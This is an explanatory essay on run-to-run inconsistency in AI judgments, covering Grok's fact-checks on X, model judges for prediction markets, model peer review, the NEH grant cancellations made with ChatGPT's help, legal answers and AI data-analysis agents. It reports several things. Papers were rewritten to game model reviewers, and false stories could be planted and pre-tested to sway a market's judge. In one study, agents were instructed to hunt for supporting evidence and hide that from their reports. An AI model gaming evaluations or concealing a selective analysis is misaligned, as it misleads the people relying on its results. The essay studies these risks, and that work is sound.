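Answers may also vary with the language of the question. During a later war, in 2026, Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* described users who asked about the same video in different languages and got entirely different answers. These are single cases, so the differences may be ordinary run-to-run noise. If language does cause them, each language community could get consistent replies and never notice that another was getting the opposite ones.

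### When every reply draws on the same evidence

The earliest screenshot of the Community Note on the airport video dates from 2:39 pm. Grok began citing the note a minute later and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was not authentic. Some replies still treated the footage as real, but accuracy improved.

The note gave otherwise separate calls the same evidence, which makes their verdicts more alike but helps only if the evidence is right. In autumn 2025, a proposed note wrongly claimed that MSNBC's footage of a protest was years old. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a screenshot of the note spread before users had finished rating it. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* reports that Grok repeated the false date, 2017, and gave the correct year two days later. Asking Grok again during those two days would have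 been a poor way to discover the mistake.

A fact-check can also be wrong when the sources it cites are accurate. DFRLab found that Grok repeatedly accepted an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, citing CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had reported correctly on the war, but their reports were not evidence that this video was real.

Grok was much more consistent on another claim from the same week. A post seen more than four million times alleged that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The same account had previously posted the story as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that they consistently called the claim impossible to verify. If Grok had answered differently 2% of the time, the chance of getting 170 consistent replies would have been only about 3%. This claim may have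 been easier than the airport video because Grok only had to notice that no reliable report supported it, rather than interpret images.

Few of the posts that people ask Grok about get a note that could make its replies more consistent. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) analysed a sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026. The requests concerned 29,294 posts that were not replies, and X eventually displayed a note on 3.3% of them. Only 55 posts had a visible note before the first request in the sample. Grok typically replied in about a minute, while the typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request. X also never displays notes that confirm a post, although Grok rated as true about half of the posts with a clear verdict.

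### How many people ask, and how good the answers are

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) was the first large count of these requests. Its latest version, from September 2026, covers 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests sent between February and September 2025 to Grok and Perplexity, a rival assistant that also answers on X. By March 2026, tens of thousands of people were asking Grok every day, according to *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

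For the same version, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3, then the model behind the chatbot, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok therefore agreed with a professional about as often as another professional did, which is a better result than 57.9% would seem on its own. But with this much disagreement among professionals, many of the posts have no clear correct label, and the comparison is little help in estimating how often Grok was wrong on the posts that do.

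The first version of the study, from February 2026, also compared Grok with Perplexity. They gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. For 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other false. In the remaining third, at least one gave a less definite answer. Counting those cases as disagreement raises the disagreement rate from 13.6% to 47.4%, and the same choice makes a large difference for the airport video.

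Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how much Grok's verdicts on a single post vary, but Wack and Warren's figures allow a rough calculation. They found 23,572 true-or-false verdicts on 19,042 posts, so at most 4,530 posts had more than one verdict. Grok called 233 posts both "true" and "false", which is at least 5% of the posts with more than one verdict.

That 5% may itself be the result of classification errors. A language model classified Grok's replies, and it differed from human readers on 3% to 4% of the replies that both had classified as true or false. If it misread 3% of replies, two identical verdicts would appear to conflict 5.8% of the time (2 × 0.03 × 0.97). On the other hand, popular posts attract many requests, so far fewer than 4,530 posts may have had several verdicts, and the share of those with a conflict could be well above 5%. These data therefore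 don't establish whether Grok is very consistent or fairly erratic.

Most users would probably not notice a conflict. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 requests of all kinds from spring 2025 and found that 76.8% of users asked only once. The true share is probably lower, because a random sample misses some of each person's requests. They also found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone except the person who asked.

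The British charity Full Fact came closer to a proper rerun in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and checked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter identification. The answers were clearly inconsistent in only "a handful of cases", although one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Breaking news is a harder test than most of these questions because there may be no settled answer.

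Outside testers also can't be sure they are testing what the public uses. In August 2026, Full Fact reported that chatbots had accepted false claims when it queried them through the interface for software developers. Google objected that the Gemini models there were out of date and that Gemini's website had consistently debunked the same claims. The website result comes from Google's own retest, but a difference between the two channels is plausible, and it would affect measurements of consistency as much as accuracy.

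### Why a market needs one authoritative run

A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Somebody has to decide afterwards whether it happened. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes how two large markets do this. At Kalshi, a team of employees checks official sources. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If somebody challenges the proposal within a set period, which happens about 1.5% of the time, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote. Otherwise, the proposed outcome stands.

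These methods produce reversals too. Bettors staked more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit. The contract first resolved as "yes", then changed to "no" after a challenge. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, gives this example in *When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter from a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies. He proposes using language models as judges instead.

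When anyone can query the model that settles a prediction market, traders can dispute a result by rerunning the prompt. Suppose the model returns "yes" on 90% of runs, including the official one. A trader who bet on "no" and sends the same prompt ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one "no" to show as evidence. An operator with a stake in the result could also rerun the prompt before announcing it, and report only the answer they prefer. The contract therefore has to state in advance which run counts and that later runs have no force.

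If a prediction market's rules name one run of the model, that run's stored answer settles the market for everyone. But if "yes" is correct, there is still a 10% chance that the stored answer is "no" and everyone who bet correctly loses.

That risk also distorts the price. Even if the event has plainly happened, a contract that pays $1 is worth only about 90 cents before the judge runs if the judge has a 90% chance of ruling correctly. Someone who reads the price as the probability of the event will mistake doubt about the judge for doubt about the event. Hall argues that traders can allow for a judge's known habits: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." This works for shared error, because if a model always treats a disputed election in the same way, traders can learn that and bet accordingly. But they can't predict a random draw, so run-to-run noise adds a small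 element of chance to every close case.

### Committing to a model and a prompt in advance

Hall proposes locking in the judge when the contract opens. The creator would record a dated version of a model, the exact prompt and the information sources on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and no single party can quietly alter. Traders could inspect these terms before betting.

This would stop anyone from choosing a convenient wording or model after the event. It wouldn't settle which run counts, because the proposal fixes neither the temperature nor the seed and doesn't rule out a second run. With a long contract, the provider could also retire the named version before the event. Traders would then have to agree on a substitute when they already know which side it is likely to favour.

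The evidence also remains open to manipulation. Hall mentions a contract about territory in Ukraine that depended on a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the outcome. With a judge model, an attacker could plant false stories in the sources that the prompt names. If the model and prompt are public, the attacker could test versions of a false story on them beforehand until one changes the verdict. Hall expects planting stories to be expensive with major news outlets but possible with smaller ones, and recommends using several sources.

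### Letting validators vote

Another design allows for differences between runs by requiring several computers to agree on whether an output is acceptable. GenLayer's *Managing Intelligent Contract Operations with the Equivalence Principle* describes it for a blockchain whose programs can query language models. The network selects the computers, called validators, at random. One of them, the leader, proposes an output, and the others decide whether it is acceptable under a standard written into the program. If they can't agree, the result may go to an appeal.

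The program's author chooses between two kinds of check. In a comparative check, every validator repeats the task and compares results. The standard might allow counts of someone's followers to differ by up to 5%, for example. In a non-comparative check, the validators only judge the leader's output, for example by asking whether a summary contains all the key points of an article. This takes less work, but in a close case the validators might accept either verdict, and the leader's single run would then decide the outcome.

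GenLayer's example of a prediction market is about a sports match and requires all validators to get exactly the same score and winner. The page describes the design but gives no results on how well it works. Copying a score from a web page is also about the easiest judgment a market could need.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what voting can do. Suppose that every computer gets "yes" with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and that a leader's verdict stands if at least three of five validators get the same one. In a single round:

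| Result of the round | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" stands | 58.6% |
| "No" stands | 4.9% |
| The validators reject the leader's verdict | 36.5% |

If a new leader and new validators try again after every rejection, "yes" eventually wins 92% of the time. This cuts the chance of a wrong settlement from 30% to 8% if "yes" is correct, but raises it from 70% to 92% if "yes" is wrong.

### Making the official run repeatable

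If a computation always gives the same result, a losing trader gains nothing from rerunning it, and others can repeat it to check that the operator reported the verdict honestly. Blockchains already rely on this principle. Kota explains that every computer in the network has to be able to verify a contract's computation for itself, so a contract can't simply query an outside service whose answer may change.

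To meet that standard, a market would need a downloadable model, a saved copy of the evidence, fixed settings and batch-invariant computation, which adds numbers in the same order however busy the server is. Zhu and Zhang's results suggest that the market should also run the model on a server handling no other requests. It is practical for a market to do this for one verdict, although the verdict in a very close case might still change.

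If the temperature is above zero, the seed needs protection too. An operator who picks it after seeing the evidence could try different seeds until the side they prefer wins. Fixing the seed when the contract opens prevents this, but it lets an attacker run the model with the same seed in advance. Drawing the seed publicly at random after trading closes and the evidence is saved would avoid both problems.

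### A test on 1,189 settled questions

In May 2026, Kota tested how often models reach the same settlement as Kalshi. The 1,189 yes-or-no questions came from markets that had closed since May 2025. For each question, three models received the same search results, which contained up to ten sources published no later than a day after the market's resolution date. In one experiment, the models answered separately. In another, they read one another's reasoning and could revise their answers before a vote.

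| Method | Agreement with Kalshi's settlement |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 82.42% |
| Majority vote of three models | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by the models' stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Discussion, then a vote | 76.11% |

Answering "no" every time would have scored 59%. The weighted vote got only about 12 more questions right than the best single model. Kota calls this gain statistically significant, but the reported tests compare the voting methods only with one another and with the discussion.

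If the models had made independent errors, a majority vote should have been right about 91% of the time. But their errors were strongly correlated, at 0.53 to 0.69. Of the 203 questions the majority got wrong, all three models were wrong on 114. A system that sent only split votes to a human would have paid the wrong side on all 114.

Some of these errors came from the search results. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 during a certain period. It did, but the search returned only old forecasts, and all three models answered "no".

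Kota blames the poor result after discussion on confident models that talked others out of correct answers, but the counts don't support this as the main cause. The models changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two among more than 3,500. Nearly all of the drop must therefore have come in the first round, before any model had seen another's reasoning. That round was supposed to repeat the first experiment's procedure, but something in the setup probably differed. Random noise would have moved answers about equally in both directions, yet separate voting was right on 117 questions that the discussion system got wrong, while the reverse was true of only 37.

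For a market, those 154 questions matter more than the difference in average accuracy, because on each of them the choice of system would have decided which side got paid. They make up 13% of the 1,170 questions that both systems answered. The paper also identifies one of the models inconsistently, as GPT-5 Nano in the description of the experiment and GPT-4o in the results. If a contract were this unclear about which model settles it, the losing side would have obvious grounds to dispute the outcome.

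Agreement between the models was still useful for deciding which questions to settle automatically. Kota divided the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median.

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 97.87% right (563 questions) | 75.42% right (415) |
| Two against one | 56.52% right (46) | 58.18% right (165) |

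Kota suggests automatically settling only the first group, which has 563 questions (47% of the total), and sending the rest to people. About 12 of those automatic settlements would still have been wrong. The error rate could be higher on new questions, because Kota used the same questions to set the confidence threshold and to test it.

The models also had to answer "yes" or "no" even when the sources didn't contain the answer. UMA's own experimental judge can return "Too Early" instead, and Kota recommends a similar option. On the S&P 500 question, that option would have let the models signal that they had only forecasts, and the market could then have had a person look up the index.

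## Peer review, grant screening and legal questions

Market settlements and Grok's replies are public, so people who rely on them can notice a contradiction. But a rejected author or applicant sees only one decision and can't tell whether a second review would have reversed it. Scientific conferences had this problem long before anyone used language models as reviewers, and one conference has measured it twice.

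### Two human committees

In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same papers. The committees made different acceptance decisions on 43 of 166 papers in 2014 (25.9%) and 203 of 882 in 2021 (23.0%), according to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026).

| 2021 experiment | Second committee: accept | Second committee: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
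| First committee: accept | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| First committee: reject | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The first committee accepted 206 papers, and the second rejected more than half of them. The overall disagreement rate was lower, at 23%, because the two committees agreed on rejecting most papers. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rates, would have disagreed on about 35% of all papers, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.34.

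These figures reflect both run-to-run noise and differences in taste between the two committees, which were made up of different people. The closest equivalent is therefore switching to a different judge model, not rerunning the same one. There is no human figure for a true rerun, because a committee can't review a paper again without remembering its first review.

Huang also used 134,912 public reviews to estimate how often a second committee would have decided differently at ICLR, a similar conference. The estimates ranged from 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. They may be slightly low, because the method gave 21.9% for committees of four, while the actual rate in the 2021 experiment was 26.6% among papers that reached a decision.

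### Committees of models

In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Google in a similar way. A model first reviewed each paper against a list of more than 60 criteria. A judge model then read pairs of papers with their reviews and picked the better paper, in up to 20,000 comparisons. A chess-style rating system turned the wins and losses into a score for each paper, and the top quarter counted as accepted.

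Two runs of the same model disagreed less often than the NeurIPS committees, and so did two models from the same company. Many pairs of models from different companies also disagreed less often than the committees, but some pairs disagreed more often than they would have by chance. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would disagree on 37.5% of them (2 × 0.25 × 0.75).

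Zhao and colleagues conclude that model reviewing can be much more consistent than human reviewing. Their results support this when one model is compared with itself or with a closely related model. But a fair comparison with two groups of people would use two unrelated models, and the results for unrelated models were mixed.

The procedure also averages out a lot of noise. The test set has about 2,700 papers, so 20,000 comparisons give each paper about 15, and each accept decision combines many verdicts. An author who receives a single review from a model doesn't benefit from this averaging. The four models (o1, o3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5) are also old now. But the conferences were much more likely to have accepted the papers with higher ratings, so the models were not just consistently wrong.

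### One model, one review

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had each of six models review ten papers ten times, scoring them from 1 to 10. The standard deviation of a paper's scores was about half a point for four of the models but 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A larger experiment in the same study tested how this affects acceptance decisions, using 504 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026, half of them accepted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once with the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native English writers and once with those typical of non-native writers, without adding grammatical mistakes. The models then reviewed both versions, and a score above 4.5 counted as an acceptance.

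| Reviewer model | Standard deviation of repeated scores | Average score | Papers with only one version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 3.6 | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 4.5 | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 4.7 | 22.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.85 | 6.1–6.2 | 24.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.52 | 7.2 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.49 | 8.0 | 0.0% |

No model significantly preferred either style, so most of the changed decisions were probably noise or one-off reactions to particular wordings. The rate of changed decisions for Gemini and GLM is about the same as for the human committees. That is a decent result for single reviews, since each NeurIPS decision drew on several reviewers and a discussion.

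Gemma's and Qwen's decisions changed least from run to run because their average scores were so far above 4.5 that they would have accepted nearly every paper, including those that ICLR rejected. An editor who chose a reviewer model by how rarely its decisions changed would have picked one of these two.

GPT-5.5, Sonnet and Qwen have almost the same standard deviation but very different rates of changed decisions, because Sonnet's scores cluster around the cut-off. A single author's risk of a changed decision also depends on how close the paper's average score is to the cut-off. If repeated scores follow a normal distribution, a paper that averages 5.0 would score below 4.5 in about 15% of Sonnet's reviews and 34% of Gemini's.

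### A preference for confident writing

Macharla Vasu and colleagues made another pair of rewrites that differed in how confident the author sounded. For example, one version "therefore introduces" a framework, while the other proposes a framework "intended to" do something. They instructed the rewriting model to leave the evidence and the scope of every claim unchanged.

All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. Sonnet showed the strongest effect, accepting only the confident version of 21.0% of papers and only the cautious version of 2.8%. Its scores averaged 4.6 for the confident version and 4.2 for the cautious one. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation between two of its reviews of the same paper, so an author who compared one review of each version could easily miss it.

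The cautious versions were heavily hedged, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above them. The models therefore seem to lower scores for heavy hedging more than they raise them for confident wording. Some of that may be reasonable, because a reader could take a heavily hedged claim to be a weaker one. An automatic check of factual consistency also gave the cautious versions the lowest score of the four kinds of rewrite, although much of the difference disappeared when the hedges were removed.

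Sonnet also agreed with human reviewers slightly better than they agreed with one another (0.882 against 0.835 on the study's measure of alignment). Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it would score the accepted one higher about 71% of the time. Despite this good average agreement with people, its scores still depended strongly on tone. An author who writes cautiously and gets a low score can't tell whether tone lowered it, because the journal never shows them the score a bolder version would have received.

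### Optimising a paper for its reviewer

Authors can also exploit such preferences. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) built a system that revises a paper's presentation until a model reviewer rates the paper more highly. The system may rewrite the abstract, introduction, discussion of earlier research and conclusion, and rephrase the methods, but it may not change data, tables, figures, equations or numerical results.

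The system first collects several reviews of the original paper. Then, for up to eight rounds, it looks for recurring complaints, edits the paper in response, and requests new reviews. It keeps each new version only if the reviews have improved.

| Reviewer model | Average score before | Average score after | Papers that gained at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
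| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

Across the three models, the average gain was 1.21 points out of 10. Part of it may be luck, since the system keeps whichever version scored best, but luck is unlikely to explain most of it. Sonnet 4.5's scores rose by 1.24 points. If its scores vary as much as Sonnet 4.6's, the best of eight single reviews would be about 0.7 points above average by chance, and averaging several reviews per round makes that figure smaller.

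In one case, a paper's score went from 3 to 6. The reviewer had complained that the authors tested their method on only two datasets. The revised text described the same two datasets as "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer then listed this as a strength. Reframing the research like this worked better than polishing sentences or reformatting tables.

Scores for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, so a journal that accepted only papers scoring 6 or more would be less exposed than one with a cut-off at 5.

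This differs from resubmitting an unchanged paper in the hope of a lucky run, because the higher score should mostly persist if the review is rerun. Making the reviewer more consistent would not help either. It might make the method easier, since an author needs fewer reviews to tell whether an edit has worked when the scores are less noisy.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In early April 2025, the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. A standard letter told grantees that their grants no longer fitted the agency's needs and priorities, but did not mention that a chatbot had helped choose which ones to cancel.

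That came out in court. The government's first set of documents contained nothing about AI, and the judge, McMahon, ordered it to produce more. The most detailed account is McMahon's decision of 7 May 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion", or DEI. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each recent grant's connection to DEI and related topics as low, medium, high or not applicable. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit in the president's office, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, wanted to find more grants to cut among those staff had marked "not applicable".

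Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No", include a brief explanation and stay under 120 characters. Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions this way, according to a list of court exhibits from the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs (ACLS, 2026). Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither official read the grant applications.

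ChatGPT returned "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. It also returned "yes" for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, giving the reason that the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law", and for digitising old concert recordings of the Boston Pops, giving the reason that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion.

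Fox combined these answers with the staff's ratings in the lists used to choose which grants to cancel. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants whose explanations showed no link to DEI, and the two officials refused. 1,057 grants lost their funding solely because of a DEI label. That number probably reflects the staff's ratings as well as ChatGPT's verdicts, since the lists included both.

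### What the court decided

McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful for three reasons. First, they punished grantees for the viewpoints the government saw in their projects, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Second, they used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics as grounds, which violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Third, DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices but did not order it to pay out the money immediately.

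The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". Officials had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's explanation.

The outcome did not depend on whether the labels were correct. The government argued that the court had to examine each grant separately to see if it really concerned DEI. McMahon replied that the harm came from a common process, in which a grant was marked for cancellation as soon as it had the label. A perfectly accurate and repeatable classifier would have led to the same ruling on free speech, because the government may not take away these grants over the views they express.

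McMahon also speculates that ChatGPT may have guessed from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but the wording of the question is a simpler explanation, because almost any project about history or culture relates "at all" to diversity in some sense. Requiring the verdict first may have made the problem worse, since unless ChatGPT reasoned before replying, its explanation could only justify an answer it had already given.

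### What an audit of the verdicts would need

The odd examples are evidence that ChatGPT's verdicts were bad, but they don't show that the verdicts were inconsistent. Each grant got only one answer, so nobody can tell whether the answer for the Roman laws grant would have been yes on every run or only occasionally.

With this many descriptions, even modest noise matters. If the flip rate were 5%, two runs over the 1,162 descriptions would disagree on about 58 of them. That might be tolerable in a survey of research topics, but here each disagreement could have decided whether a scholar on unpaid leave kept a $60,000 grant.

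An auditor would start with the exact question and the descriptions, which are among the court exhibits. The auditor would also need to know which version of ChatGPT Fox used, with what settings, and whether each description went into a new chat. A rerun without the original version would test a different model. If Fox put many descriptions into one chat, earlier answers could have influenced later ones, and the order of the grants would matter too.

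Running each description ten times would take 11,620 requests and would show which verdicts were close. The next step would be to change the question, for instance by defining DEI or by asking whether a project "promotes" it. Many grants might consistently get a yes to the original question and a no to the new one. Finally, to find the mistakes ChatGPT makes every time, people who know the subject would have to read a sample of the full applications, including some that had received a no.

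The NEH's usual procedure has more of these safeguards. Panels of outside experts assess an application, staff make a recommendation, a council reviews it, and the chair makes the final decision. Such panels also disagree, as the NeurIPS experiments suggest, but each later stage gives people another chance to notice an error.

### Asking a model who should win a case

Lawyers and judges may also ask a model a question once and rely on the answer. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested how consistently models answer 500 questions drawn from real court cases. For each question, they gave the models the facts and both sides' arguments and asked which side should win. They repeated the identical question several times at temperature zero.

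Claude 3.5 switched sides on roughly a tenth of the questions, Gemini 1.5 on about half, and GPT-4o on a share in between. These shares count every question with at least one different answer, so they are higher than the flip rates would be. The models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models switch sides. The questions were also hard, with a serious argument on each side.

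Even so, a changed answer is unusually harmful in legal advice. Two clients with the same dispute could ask the same model and get opposite advice, and one might settle while the other went to court. Neither would normally learn what the model told the other.

US courts often have to decide what a word means to an ordinary speaker, for example whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Not Ready for the Bench*, Purushothama and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models, which are trained on vast amounts of ordinary writing, could provide evidence on such questions. They asked models the same questions in different formats. Changing the format could completely change a model's conclusion, and the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

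A judge who wants to cite a model on the meaning of a word would therefore have to ask the question in several formats, not just rerun one, and report all the answers. The correlation between the model's answers and people's matters even more here than in most uses of model judgments, because the court is trying to find out what ordinary speakers understand by the word.

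## When the judgment is a whole data analysis

Researchers also give models a dataset and a hypothesis and let them carry out the whole analysis. The model works as an AI agent, which means it can run code and respond to the results. It cleans the data, chooses a statistical method and reports whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. This judgment depends on dozens of earlier choices, and any of them can differ in a rerun.

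### Reproducibility and robustness

A finding is analytically reproducible if the same data and code give the same result. It is analytically robust if the result also holds under other defensible choices, such as a different way of handling missing values. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had AI agents test ten studies from a management journal for both. The agents reproduced the main result of every study. They then ran 1,755 alternative analyses that another agent had accepted as valid. The share of alternatives that kept both the direction and the statistical significance of the published result ranged from 0%, for two of the studies, to 78%.

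Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the text and data of 180 published studies and had it write its own analysis of each one five times. In 80% of the 169 studies with a usable result, the majority of the five runs reached the published conclusion, but the average effect across runs was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in only 24% of them. The model chose its own methods and sometimes had only data from a later replication, so its effects could differ from the published ones even if the original calculations were correct. Because both percentages combine the five runs, they don't show how often a single run would have reached a different conclusion.

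### Human teams with the same data

Human analysts disagree too. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for light-skinned players. Across their analyses, the teams used 21 different combinations of other factors to adjust their estimates.

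In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the teams disagreed even on the direction of the effect. In *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues had 164 teams test the same hypotheses about a financial market. The spread between teams, which the participants underestimated, was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis.

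Part of this disagreement may arise because the teams were answering different questions. Engzell (2023) notes in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the immigration data contained two measures of immigration and six of policy support, covering areas from pensions to housing. Immigration could reduce support for housing benefits without affecting support for pensions, so two teams with opposite results might both be right. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), who reanalysed the soccer data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, also dispute that the spread in results discredits social science.

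### Reruns with nothing changed

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) ran identical prompts repeatedly. Six models analysed 12 years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. They had to identify people who had been reappointed, calculate each department's yearly reappointment rate, and test whether the rate depended on the number of appointments. Each combination of model, temperature and style of instructions ran ten times, for 480 attempts in total.

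The estimated relationship was positive in some runs and negative in others, and results varied even at temperature zero. In most runs, the relationship was not statistically significant, so estimates with opposite signs usually supported the same conclusion. A few runs would have led a reader to report an effect. The models could not inspect their code's output and correct the code, which may have made their results less consistent than an agent's would be.

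A model can return the same result on every run and still return a different one when the request is reworded. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models selected genes from experimental data, and each returned the same set every time it was given the same request. When the wording changed slightly, the old and new sets overlapped completely for Claude, by 85% for ChatGPT, and by only 15% for Gemini.

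Gao and Xiao ran a larger experiment before they assessed the ten papers. They gave the same ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 to 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed. No agent was assigned a belief or told to favour a result.

Switching models mattered more than rerunning the same one. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation measures, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. Two Sonnet agents would therefore differ on this choice about 23% of the time and two Opus agents never, but a Sonnet agent and an Opus agent would differ 87% of the time. A researcher who reran only Opus would see every run use the variance ratio and might not realise there was a choice.

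### One early choice carried through to the conclusion

One of the six hypotheses was about trading volume. Agents that measured it in dollars typically found it had risen by 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found it had fallen by 4.6% a year. This choice explained 95% of the variance in the agents' answers. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates lay within 0.25 percentage points of each other.

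Both answers can be true, because when the price of a share rises, people can trade fewer shares for more money. They seem to conflict only when they are summarized as "volume rose" and "volume fell". A more precise question would have removed most of this disagreement, but some of the agents' choices are of a different kind. For one measure of market efficiency, the typical trend was −0.6% or +1.6% a year, depending on whether the agent ignored the sign of a correlation.

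In the New Brunswick analyses, the models made the influential choices earlier, while preparing the data. Suppose a department made ten appointments in 2016, five of them to people who had served before, and one of those five was last appointed in 2013. If the model's code skips the 2013 file, that person looks like a new appointee, and the department's reappointment rate falls from 50% to 40%. The regression then uses the wrong rate without any error message. Cui and Alexander found that some models did leave out files, and others differed in how they sorted records or treated missing department names.

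A later choice can change the verdict without changing the estimate. An effect of 0.27 with a standard error of 0.10 is 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is significant by the usual threshold of about two. With a standard error of 0.15, the same effect is 1.8 standard errors from zero, so it is not significant. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) traced the choices in 204 AI analyses of the soccer data and found that the method of calculating standard errors affected the verdict nearly three times as much as any other choice.

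However, when Balaji and colleagues used the choices to predict the results of analyses they had held back, they could explain only 29% of the variation in verdicts and 8% of the variation in effect size. A single decisive choice, like the one between dollars and shares, may therefore be unusual.

### Assigned beliefs and instructions to find support

Those 204 analyses come from *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). Four models tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets: the soccer data, a trial of AI help for programmers and a long-running US election survey. The researchers fixed in advance which quantity the agents had to estimate, so the agents could not disagree about that. An AI auditor read the full record of all 4,946 runs and accepted 67%.

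The agents worked under five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, one described it as implausible, and two told the agent to search for supporting evidence. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most insistent instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset.

We can learn little about ordinary users from that range, because under the most insistent instructions the agent had to maximise the evidence by any means and not mention this in its report. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. On the election survey, results also varied widely under the neutral instructions, although those runs came from four different models.

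*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that giving an AI agent a belief can be enough to shift the result of its data analysis. For each of four disputed questions, including whether coffee affects health and whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, 20 agents were given one belief and 20 the opposing one. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none were told to reach a particular result. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap between the agents appeared even when the data had been shuffled to remove any real relationship.

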